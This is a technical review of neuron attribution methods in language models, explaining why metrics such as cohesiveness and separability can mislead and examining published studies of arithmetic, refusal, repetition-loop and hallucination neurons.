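### A wrong attribution that passes both tests

Imagine two arithmetic datasets in multiple-choice format, so that the model answers every question with a letter from A to D. The dataset for the other capability, factual recall, is free-form, with prompts like "The capital of Sweden is". The attribution method selects 100 neurons per dataset. In both arithmetic sets, the same 60 neurons help the model to answer with a letter, and the other 40 differ from one set to the other. Then

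cohesiveness = 60 / (100 + 100 − 60) = 60 / 140 = 0.43

which is about 3,000 times the chance level in a model of this size. The recall dataset never calls for a letter, so its set has almost nothing in common with the arithmetic sets, and separability is close to 1. Both scores look excellent, but the method hasn't found a single neuron that does arithmetic.

The statistical safeguards don't catch the mistake of taking answer-format neurons for arithmetic neurons. If the 40 unshared neurons are noise that changes with every sample, split-half agreement within each arithmetic dataset is also 0.43, so the two datasets agree as well as the method allows. With more datasets of the same kind, a permutation test would also give a tiny p-value, because the answer format changes whenever the capability does. Switching the neurons off might not expose the mistake either, since a model without its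 answer-format neurons would probably fail the arithmetic questions and still name Stockholm.

The always-on neurons that Yavuz found with questions about capital cities are a real example. When he reworded the questions, the effects of zeroing the neurons correlated at 0.96 or higher with the original effects across all subsets of the 12 neurons. When he swapped the two answer options, the same neuron was still the strongest for all ten questions. But he always measured the effect on the gap between the two option letters, so these tests could not show whether the neurons matter for capital cities or for the answer format. For any such demonstration, he recommends adding a control that changes the content, such as activations from other questions, to the usual comparison with random neurons.

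### Redundancy and low cohesiveness

Suppose a model contains two groups of 100 neurons, either of which can do addition without the other. A method that looks for a small sufficient set needs to find only one of them. If slight differences in the data lead it to pick group A on one dataset and group B on another, both sets are correct, but their overlap J is zero. The random method gets the same scores, with no overlap across datasets for the same capability and none between capabilities.

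A transfer test can distinguish these two cases, but counting shared neurons cannot. The researcher takes the neurons located on one dataset and checks whether they support the capability on the other. Group A would pass this test, and random neurons would fail it.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran this kind of test on connections between model components. They kept the task constant (copying a token from earlier in the prompt) and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The selected connections differed between rare and common tokens, but those specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. They attribute the differences to the greedy pruning algorithm, which has to choose among redundant connections and can choose differently when the input changes slightly. The same procedure did detect a difference in small models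 they had trained to use two separate rules, so it was not simply too insensitive.

A method that scores neurons individually can also miss redundant ones. If the model answers correctly as long as either of two neurons is active, then setting only one to zero changes nothing, and P(āᵢ) − P(0) is zero for both. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline would leave both out of the located set, although the model would fail if both were set to zero.

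### Shared machinery and low separability

If two capabilities use some of the same neurons, a correct attribution must show that overlap. Addition and the recall of dates both involve numbers, so a model may well use some of the same neurons to read digits for both. Suppose each capability uses 100 neurons and they share 50. A perfect attribution would then have J = 50/150 = 0.33 and a separability of only 0.67. A method with a separability of 0.95 would be wrong, because its two sets could share at most ten neurons, so at least 40 of the 50 shared neurons would be missing from one set or the other.

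Higher separability is therefore not always better. The correct value depends on how much the model reuses components across tasks, which is usually part of what researchers want to find out. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable components and that reuse may help models generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six of their tasks shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mainly to the beginning-of-text marker. A component like this may be necessary for arithmetic even if it does nothing specific to numbers.

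Opposing capabilities can also share a neuron because it switches between them. A model that sometimes recites from memory and sometimes infers from the context could have a neuron whose high activation favours memory and whose low activation favours the context. This neuron would be among the most important for both capabilities, so selecting neurons by absolute score would put it in both located sets. That would lower separability, even though the neuron best explains how the model switches between the two. Selecting by signed score might avoid the problem, since the neuron could rank near the top for one capability and near the bottom for the other.

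### Trait and method in psychology

Psychologists have long faced the answer-format problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every psychological test is a "trait-method unit". Its score reflects both the trait, such as honesty or hunger, and the method used to measure it, such as a questionnaire or an interview.

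In a 1937 study of rats' drives, hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87. This was about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of hunger (0.83) or of thirst (0.92). But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box, so the wheel scores largely reflected how rats behave in wheels.

Convergent validity means that independent measurements of the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measurements of supposedly different traits don't agree too closely. Cohesiveness and separability are the equivalents for neurons, with the capability as the trait and everything else about the dataset as the method. However, Campbell and Fiske use "validity" only for agreement between very different methods, and call agreement between very similar methods "reliability". They treat the two as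 regions on a continuum, with split-half agreement closer to reliability.

Their remedy is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to compare all the correlations. With overlaps in place of correlations and answer format as the method, their four requirements become:

1. Sets for the same capability in different formats overlap substantially.
2. They overlap more than sets that share neither capability nor format.
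3. They overlap more than sets for different capabilities in the same format.
4. The pattern of overlaps among capabilities is the same in every format. For example, if addition is closer to subtraction than to recall in multiple-choice questions, the same is true in free-form ones.

Campbell and Fiske remark that the second requirement may seem too obvious to state, but that published tests often fail it. They thought that failing the third was typical of research on individual differences.

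The attribution algorithm is also part of the method, and here Li and Subramani report a clear failure of the third requirement. For attention heads and whole blocks, the sets that two algorithms located for the same task had a J of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for one algorithm on two different tasks, so the choice of algorithm made more difference than the choice of task. The results were better for neurons, because although the two algorithms' sets for the same task had a J of only 0.16, the sets for different tasks had near-zero overlap for almost every pair.

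*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the framework to 56 AI benchmarks. It checks whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models in a similar order, and whether benchmarks that share only a method agree more than they should.

Statisticians have also built more elaborate models to separate trait from method, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these often have convergence problems and leave it unclear which is trait and which is method. Comparing overlaps directly avoids the convergence problems, but the ambiguity remains because what counts as trait or method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. For someone studying how models handle multiple-choice questions, the 60 answer-format neurons are the ones of interest.

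### Crossing capability with format, topic and language

The smallest crossed design for the arithmetic example has four datasets: arithmetic and recall, each in multiple-choice and free-form versions. Suppose again that each located set has 100 neurons, of which 60 are stable and 40 change with every sample. The expected Jaccard index depends on what the stable neurons do:

| Datasets compared | Capability neurons | Answer-format neurons | 30 of each | Always-on neurons |
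|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, same format | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same capability, different format | 0.43 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Different capability, same format | 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Different capability, different format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The flawed design compared two arithmetic datasets in one format with a recall dataset in another. It therefore used only the top and bottom rows of the table, where capability neurons and answer-format neurons give the same values, and left out the middle rows, where the values differ.

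Researchers can treat topic and language the same way. Questions about football may require subtraction (the margin of a 5–2 win) or recall (the winner of the 1966 World Cup), and both kinds can be written in English or French. Two capabilities, two formats, two topics and two languages make 16 datasets and 120 pairs. The hardest test compares the eight pairs that share only the capability with the eight pairs that share everything except the capability. If the first group still overlaps more, format, topic and language can't explain the difference.

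A crossed design controls only for the features it varies, so other features can still correlate with the capability. For example, arithmetic questions contain digits and many recall questions don't, though adding recall questions about years would reduce that difference. One capability may also be much harder for the model than the other, in which case the located neuron sets may partly reflect uncertainty about the answer.

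A high separability score also applies only to the capabilities compared. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show that a measure of trait A differs from measures of B and C, but never that it differs from measures of all other traits. They expected social poise to be easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, and wanted researchers to compare it with leadership as well. Similarly, neurons attributed to arithmetic would easily pass a comparison with poetry. Counting and reading dates would be harder comparisons and would reveal more about what the neurons do.

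Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of the same trait disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The last is quite plausible for language models. A model may solve "17 + 25" and a word problem about apples with mostly different neurons, in which case "arithmetic" is a useful category for people but doesn't match how the model works. Redundancy among neurons is a fourth possibility, and only a transfer test can distinguish it from the others.

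### When several attributions are equally good

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Someone who observes only the sum a + b cannot identify a and b. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork.

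One study found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. A second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that tracked the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because some of the subnetworks presumably contain others. The matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, since they are conflicting accounts of what the network computes.

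It's unclear how this carries over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also have much more to learn. Choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

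Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative sets of connections in GPT-2 that could complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They selected a set that could do the task with all other connections removed, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing any connection in that set. The two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100 per cent accuracy but shared only 96 connections (J = 0.041). Random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

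This shows that very different sets can exist, but because the search penalised overlap, it does not show that an ordinary repetition would find them. Removing either set reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though more than 90 per cent of the other set's connections remained, so neither is simply a spare for the other. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish their result from backup components, which become active only after the main ones are damaged.

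Several sets of neurons may explain a behaviour equally well, and whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model's behaviour. A team that only wants to switch a behaviour off can use any set that works. But cohesiveness is a proxy for correctness only if there is one correct set. If there are several, agreement across datasets may only reflect how the method breaks ties. For example, a method that always picks the lower-numbered of two equally good neurons would be more cohesive, but no more correct, than one that picks at random.

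### When individual neurons are recoverable in theory

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove conditions under which training gives each neuron a single meaning. In their model, n latent variables z (such as how much a text has to do with arithmetic or with law) underlie the data, and a network with m neurons learns to predict a label. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the label. If m is at least n′, every optimal network has activations of the form

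h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a matrix of weights and ν(z) is a remainder with no effect on the output. The part of the activations that matters is therefore a set of weighted sums of the latent variables. Nothing so far favours weights that give each variable its own neuron.

Separability can be zero even when a model keeps two capabilities perfectly apart. Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t, where s is an arithmetic signal and t is a legal one. The next layer can recover both exactly, as s = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and t = (h₁ − h₂)/2, so the model keeps arithmetic and law apart. But each capability needs both neurons, so a correct attribution would return the same two neurons for both, with a separability of zero.

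Zhou and Klindt need several further conditions to obtain one neuron per latent variable. There must be as many neurons as latent variables, and all of the variables must matter for the label (m = n = n′). Activations must be non-negative, with fixed variance within each class, and training must find the optimal network with the lowest average squared activation. The latent variables must also be non-negative, with independent exponential distributions within each class. Only the order of the neurons and the scale of each then remain undetermined.

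Roughly, a neuron that adds two variables uses more energy than a neuron that carries one, because it needs a higher average activation for the same amount of variation. An exponential variable has a mean equal to its standard deviation, whereas the sum of two independent ones of the same size has a mean 1.41 times its standard deviation. Subtracting them, as h₂ does, would sometimes make the activation negative.

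If m is smaller than n′, the best network generally distorts the latent variables, and even weighted sums of them are not recoverable. Sparse dictionary learning, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, can recover the individual variables from mixed activations if only a few are active at a time and the weights meet an additional condition. But it recovers directions across many neurons, so this result supports sparse autoencoders rather than neuron attribution.

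In simulations, Zhou and Klindt found that the one-to-one result held under moderate violations of several assumptions, including the exponential distribution, but deteriorated substantially when the latent variables could be negative. Language models violate more than one of the conditions. In a gated feed-forward block, uᵢ · x can be negative, so a neuron's activation can be too. Nobody knows how many latent variables there are in language, and the number is very unlikely to match the number of neurons. The theorem also concerns a layer from which the network computes its prediction directly, whereas most claims about arithmetic neurons concern middle and later layers, whose output is processed further.

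Some indirect evidence suggests that the theory is relevant anyway. In GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other models, as expected if different models recovered the same latent variables. The relationship was weaker than in vision models. Arora and colleagues' success with subject–verb agreement also suggests that neurons can be useful units in practice. But the theorem doesn't explain why neurons worked there, so it gives no assurance that they will work for arithmetic or refusal.

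## Repeating the attribution on other samples, wordings, datasets and methods

Researchers can repeat a neuron attribution with a small change, such as a new random seed, or a large one, such as a different dataset or attribution method. The meaning of agreement between two runs depends on what changed, because anything that stayed the same may be the reason they agree. Published results range from a Jaccard index (J) above 0.9 to almost no overlap, and the design of the comparison explains much of that range.

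### Changing only the random seed

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, looked for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests in ten open models. They gave each model harmful prompts, such as "How to make a bomb?", and equally many harmless questions, and recorded the highest value that each unit reached on each prompt. In every layer they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, then kept units with a positive weight more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. (Their units are gᵢ · x and uᵢ · x, the two quantities behind a neuron's activation in a gated block, which they count separately.)

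When they changed only the probe's training seed, J averaged 0.768. It was 0.905 and 0.876 for the two Llama models, but 0.633 to 0.735 for the Qwen 2.5 and Phi models. They attribute the differences mainly to redundant neurons and neurons near the threshold.

These values are less impressive than they look, because every run used the same prompts and activations, so all the disagreement comes from training the probe. With thousands of units per layer, many combinations of weights can separate the prompts about equally well, and the seed influences which combination training produces. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest score, more than a fifth of the located set changed with the seed.

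Even perfect agreement between seeds would be weak evidence that the selected neurons are involved in refusal, because a probe that had only learned to detect the words "How to" could select the same neurons every time.

### New examples of the same behaviour

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the examples in *Capability Localization*. Their method, commonality neuron localization, extends integrated gradients from single prompts to a whole dataset. For each token of the reference answer, they calculate the usual integrated-gradients score, where P is the probability the model gives that token after the question and the preceding answer tokens. They average the scores over all tokens and examples, then keep the neurons whose scores are unusually far from the mean in either direction. Their formula sets the cutoff at six times the variance, though they presumably mean the standard deviation.

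If the scores followed a bell curve, only about two neurons in a billion would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. The method selected about 490 neurons in Llama 2 7B, or 0.14 per cent, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The distribution must therefore have a long tail of a few hundred neurons with extreme scores.

Huang and colleagues split 1,600 GSM8K problems into two halves and located neurons on each. The overlap rate was 96.42 per cent, equivalent to a J of 0.931. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap rate ranged from 83.6 to 98.3 per cent. The rate rose as they added examples and then levelled off.

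The 96.42 per cent is a split-half agreement, so it shows that the method gives a stable result on GSM8K, not that the neurons do arithmetic. Both halves contain the same kind of question and the same style of worked solution. Because the score averages over every token of the solution, a neuron that helps the model write in that style counts as much as one that helps it calculate. Always-on neurons like those Yavuz found would also appear in both halves.

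Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, got very different results from single examples. They studied a failure of Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to get stuck when they write long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave mostly correct names for the first 47 and then repeated "Volans" until the end. For each neuron in a chosen layer, they calculated

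score(i) = − Σₚ aᵢ(p) × ∂ log P(loop token) / ∂aᵢ(p)

where p runs over positions in the text. The score estimates how much the log probability of the repeated token would change if the neuron were zero, so neurons that promote the loop have negative scores.

They repeated the attribution on several generations that looped after the same prompt. In E4B, the complete rankings had an average correlation of 0.056, and the overlap of the top 100 neurons was 0.097. For the 31B model, the figures were 0.122 and 0.205. An overlap of 0.097 is about ten times the chance level in a layer of 10,000 neurons, but if the figure is an overlap rate, roughly 90 of the top 100 neurons changed from one loop to the next. In six new captures per model, the layer whose removal had the largest effect was never the one originally selected.

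The number of examples could explain much of the contrast with GSM8K. Huang and colleagues averaged over about 800 problems in each half, while these rankings came from single generations. Li and Subramani found that only 3.9 per cent of a typical prompt's neurons recurred in at least half of the prompts for the same task, which also suggests that a single prompt gives a highly unstable set. Averaging brings out whatever the examples have in common, which may be the capability, the format or general fluency.

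### Useful neurons from an unstable ranking

Lazaridis and colleagues used the rankings only to suggest candidates. They then changed the weights of candidate neurons, let the model write complete answers, and kept the changes that reduced looping. They removed the contribution of three of the 430,080 neurons in E4B and of 1,062 neurons in the 31B model. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks called experts, they switched off three experts instead.

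They tested these edits with new seeds on six prompts that they hadn't used for selection. Four were paraphrases of earlier prompts, and two asked for new lists. Across the four models, the number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 generations:

| Model | Loops before, out of 96 | Loops after, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 13 | 3 |

As a control, they made five random edits per model, each with the same number of units in the same layers as the selected edit. They ran every model with and without "thinking", a stretch of reasoning before the answer. The selected edit beat all five random ones for E4B in both modes, for E2B without thinking, and for the 31B model with thinking. For the 26B model, and for E2B with thinking, the selected edit's loop rate was within the range of the random edits.

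A useless edit would beat all five random ones by luck about one time in six, so a single win is weak evidence. Four wins in eight comparisons would happen by luck only about 3 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't quite. The small number of prompts is a more serious limitation. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the similarity of answers to the same prompt, the pooled reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each model included zero.

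Reversing the sign of the title's "one neuron", neuron 3513 in layer 10 of E2B, eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 generations used to select it. On held-out prompts, it only reduced the loops from six to four, fixing five but causing three new ones. The two-neuron edit in the table did better, but it also made the model less likely to finish its lists.

The E4B result shows that an attribution can be useful even if repeating it gives a very different ranking. One possible reason is redundancy. When Lazaridis and colleagues set the three most loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 of E2B to zero, four loops remained, each repeating a constellation name, and they concluded that other neurons in the layer could sustain the failure. If many neurons contribute to a loop, two rankings may identify different neurons and both be useful. Low agreement between rankings would then weaken the claim that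 these particular neurons are the mechanism, without casting doubt on whether changing them works.

### Rewording a single fact

Huang and colleagues also tested whether attributions for individual facts stay consistent when the wording changes. They took 1,000 facts from the dataset CounterFact and had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt four times. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" became "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". They compared the five versions in pairs, using the model GPT-J and three existing methods.

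The knowledge-neuron method, which uses integrated gradients, located about 15 neurons per prompt. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name, then restores the original values one layer at a time to see how far the right answer recovers. Huang and colleagues kept the three best layers. The third method, knowledge circuits, removes connections between components one by one and keeps those that matter for the answer.

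Their introduction and their detailed results assign the figures to different methods:

| Method | Agreement in the introduction | Agreement in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | 32.7% | 7.2% |

The detailed figures are probably correct, since they also appear in the paper's final comparison of methods. The 7.2 per cent may be on a different scale from the other two, because the test for circuits checked whether they were the same, and a circuit that differed in one connection would presumably fail.

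Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is faithful to individual facts. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a fact is stored in one definite set of 15 neurons, but an overlap of 37.3 per cent is far above chance. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, so two random sets of 15 neurons would overlap by about 0.003 per cent on average, less than a ten-thousandth of the observed figure. For causal tracing, two random sets of three layers out of 28 would overlap by 11 per cent on average, so the observed 32.7 per cent is only three times the chance level.

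Huang and colleagues don't report how much the neuron sets for different facts overlap. If the sets for Danielle Darrieux and another French speaker also overlapped by 37 per cent, the located neurons might relate to languages, or simply to completing a sentence. An overlap of 1 per cent between those sets would make the original 37 per cent good evidence of fact-specific neurons.

They do report a comparison with random neurons for the usual check on knowledge neurons, which is to double or zero their activations and see whether the probability of the right answer moves in the expected direction:

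| Change | Expected effect on the right answer | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the activations | More probable | 85.1% of prompts | 72.3% of prompts |
| Set the activations to zero | Less probable | 72.4% of prompts | 82.6% of prompts |

Zeroing random neurons lowered the probability more often than zeroing the located ones, so the check is poor evidence for the attribution. However, the table only counts how often the probability rose or fell, not by how much. It would look the same if the located neurons caused large drops and the random ones tiny drops.

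In its final comparison of methods, *Capability Localization* compares the 96.4 per cent for commonality neurons with the 37.3 per cent for knowledge neurons as part of its argument that capabilities can be localized and individual facts cannot. However, the first figure comes from comparing two averages over hundreds of problems, while the second comes from comparing single prompts. A fairer test would locate neurons for one word problem in five wordings, or average the score for one fact over hundreds of wordings.

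### The same sum with a different task

Huang and colleagues then kept the content of a prompt the same and changed the task. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the correct answer to "1+1=?" and the second asks for Python code for "1+1=?". This is a good idea because the numbers can't cause any difference between the two located sets.

They report an overlap of 15.6 per cent between the two versions of the same sum, 7.3 per cent among all prompts that ask for an answer, and 8.6 per cent among all prompts that ask for code. They interpret these figures as a sign that particular parameters correspond to what prompts for the same task have in common. But prompts with the same sum overlap more than prompts with the same task, which at face value suggests the opposite.

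In fact the figures are not comparable, because they come from different formulas. Let Aₖ be the set located for the answer version of sum k, Bₖ the set for the code version, and N the number of neurons in the model. Then

between tasks = (1/n) × Σₖ |Aₖ ∩ Bₖ| / N

within a task = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ| / N

The first formula averages the overlap between pairs of sets. The second counts only neurons that are in all 1,000 sets, which is much stricter. A neuron with a 99.9 per cent chance of being in each set would have a 37 per cent chance of being in all of them.

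The denominator, all the neurons in the model, is also puzzling. If a typical pair of sets shared 15.6 per cent of them, each set would contain tens of thousands of neurons, but the same kind of score located only about 15 per fact. The actual calculation probably differed from the printed one.

Comparing pairs of answer prompts with different sums would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't control for wording, because all prompts for the same task share an instruction and differ only in the sum. Similarly, if every programming prompt contained the word "Python", neurons that respond to that word would look like programming neurons.

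### Other datasets for the same capability

A second dataset is a better test than a second half, provided that it really differs from the first. Huang and colleagues compared the neurons located on five datasets: GSM8K and Meta Math for mathematics, Emotion and IMDB for sentiment, and Code25K for programming. These are the overlap rates in per cent, apparently for Llama 2 7B:

| | GSM8K | Meta Math | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
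|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 92 | 40 | 42 | 15 |
| Emotion | 40 | 41 | 98 | 43 | 13 |
| Code25K | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 90 |

Attributions from the two mathematics datasets agree almost as well as those from two halves of GSM8K. But many Meta Math questions are rewritten GSM8K questions, so the 92 per cent agreement is closer to the result of a rewording test than of a test on new material.

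The neurons attributed to sentiment are clearly not consistent across datasets. Those for Emotion and IMDB overlap by 43 per cent, barely more than the 40 per cent between Emotion and GSM8K. Noise can't explain this, because repeating the attribution within either sentiment dataset gives an overlap of at least 96 per cent. The labels may explain it, since they are names of emotions in Emotion and judgements on a film in IMDB, and the score depends on the probability of those exact words.

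All of these overlaps are far above the chance level of about 0.2 per cent. Huang and colleagues explain the 40 per cent overlap between GSM8K and Emotion by skills that both require, such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions. That may well be right, but the same explanation could apply to the 43 per cent overlap between the two sentiment datasets. If it does, there is little evidence of sentiment neurons.

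Fine-tuning gave similar results. Huang and colleagues trained only the located neurons on one dataset and measured the change in accuracy on that dataset and the others. Training the GSM8K neurons on GSM8K raised accuracy by 25 points on GSM8K and 22 on Meta Math, which they take as evidence of a mathematical capability. But training the Emotion neurons on Emotion raised accuracy by 24 points on GSM8K and 25 on Meta Math.

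The model's accuracy on GSM8K was zero before training. Training an equal number of random neurons raised it to only 5 per cent after ten passes through the data, and training the Code25K neurons on code didn't raise it at all, so the choice of neurons and data mattered. But accuracy was close to 25 per cent after training the GSM8K neurons, the Emotion neurons, or all the neurons outside the located set. If the questions had four options, the model could have reached 25 per cent by learning to answer with a letter and guessing, without improving at mathematics.

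Erasing the GSM8K neurons instead lowered accuracy by 16 points on Emotion and 37 on IMDB. Erasing the Emotion neurons had almost the same effect, with losses of 14 and 36 points. Accuracy on GSM8K couldn't fall because it was already zero. Although each set was extremely stable across halves, neither test separated mathematics from sentiment.

Behrouzi and colleagues compared two datasets of harmful prompts and found an average J of 0.902. In nine of the ten models, J was higher between datasets than between seeds. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.839 between datasets and 0.633 between seeds.

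Surprisingly, the attribution seemed to change less with new data than with a new seed on the same data, probably because the comparison between datasets kept the rest of the set-up fixed. If that included the seed, both probes started from the same random weights. A probe with more weights than training prompts can keep part of its starting values, which would make the two sets of located neurons more alike.

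Both runs also used the same harmless prompts, which came from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions. Units that distinguish a short request from a reasoning question would therefore appear in both sets, even if they had nothing to do with harm. A stronger test would use a new seed and new harmless prompts, such as "How to make bread?", that resemble the harmful ones.

Behrouzi and colleagues also showed that training only the selected units, in groups with shared updates, reduced the success rate of attacks on the models from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about location, because LoRA, a common method that makes small updates without selecting neurons, reduced the rate to 7.6 per cent in the same experiment.

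### Hallucination neurons

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, announced that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons can predict whether it is hallucinating. They asked six models trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of its contribution relative to the block's whole output,

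contribution(i) = ‖aᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖block output‖

and trained a sparse probe with an L1 penalty on these values. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

The probe also worked on questions from other sources. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, it was 66.0 to 75.5 per cent accurate, compared with 52.8 to 66.9 per cent for probes using the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?", it reached 96.7 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on such questions was 43.1 per cent, lower than the 50.6 per cent with random neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination rather than peculiarities of one dataset.

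Their experiment located the neurons once and then applied the same probe elsewhere, without testing whether a new attribution on BioASQ would find the same neurons. Cavus and colleagues pointed out this gap in September 2026 and addressed it by running separate attributions on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The sets of neurons found on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, so no neuron was in all three sets.

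Yet the probes transferred. The measure here is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Probe trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ using none of the neurons that the BioASQ attribution had selected. The probe trained on TriviaQA scored slightly higher on NQ-Open than the NQ-Open probe did.

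Sparse selection can produce exactly this combination. Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every prompt, and the probe needs a total weight w on their common signal. It can divide w into w₁ and w₂ in any proportion. The L1 penalty is then

λ₁ (|w₁| + |w₂|) = λ₁ w

for every division into non-negative parts, so it doesn't matter to the probe which neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty, λ₂ (w₁² + w₂²), would be lowest if both got half. In practice the two neurons differ slightly, so the sample decides which one gets the weight, perhaps neuron 1 on TriviaQA and neuron 2 on BioASQ. The located sets would have no overlap, but the TriviaQA probe would still work on BioASQ, because neuron 1 carries the same signal there.

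The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Most of the selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unshared, so these neurons needn't be duplicates. Cavus and colleagues don't report whether the neurons selected on NQ-Open correlate with those selected on BioASQ, which would be the most direct test.

Successful transfer doesn't show that the shared signal is hallucination. In one version of the experiment, an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Answers to questions with long reference answers would then often count as hallucinated, and a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. It could also respond to how obscure the subject is.

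Cavus and colleagues made one comparison that changed both the dataset and the model. They compared the neurons for TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B with those for BioASQ in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and report a J of 0.231 with a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³. (Neuron numbers are comparable here only because the two models are related. In models trained separately, neuron 4146 of one has no connection with neuron 4146 of the other.) The sets contained nine and seven neurons, of which three were the same:

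J = 3 / (9 + 7 − 3) = 3/13 = 0.231

J would be 0.143 with one fewer shared neuron and 0.333 with one more. The p-value rules out random selection from the whole model, but it doesn't make 0.231 a precise estimate. If refitting the probe swaps one neuron for a correlated neighbour, J changes by about 0.1.

One of the three shared neurons, number 3593 in layer 26, shows how arbitrary membership in a set can be. It was in MedGemma's set for BioASQ and Gemma's set for NQ-Open, but it can't have been in Gemma's set for BioASQ, because Gemma's two sets had no neurons in common.

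Cavus and colleagues say that their results refine the original claim rather than refute it. They accept that sparse probes can detect hallucinations and that the selected neurons have some causal effect, but reject the idea that these neurons are a unique location. The claim about detection is well supported. The causal effect is small, and it's odd that removing "hallucination neurons" made the answers less accurate. On TriviaQA, setting the nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent.

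### Agreement between methods

Finally, the attribution can be repeated with a different method. Cavus and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty of their probe with an L2 penalty and kept the same number of top neurons. With the same data and activations, the L2 probe's top neurons included only one of the ten that the L1 probe had selected on TriviaQA, two of the eight on BioASQ, and none of the four on NQ-Open. This is expected when neurons are correlated, and it means that the selection depends heavily on a technical choice unrelated to hallucination.

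Older work treats agreement between methods as evidence of correctness. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six methods for finding units for linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, in BERT and two similar models. The units were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. Since there were no known correct answers, Fan and colleagues used an idea from voting theory, that a unit is more likely to be important if many methods select it.

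The usual test trains a classifier on the selected units and measures its accuracy. There was good reason to look for an alternative, because the classifier still reached 92 per cent with 100 random units, compared with 95 to 98 per cent with the units that four of the methods selected. It can evidently learn the task from almost any units. Antverg and Belinkov had already warned, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, that this test favours attribution methods that use a classifier themselves.

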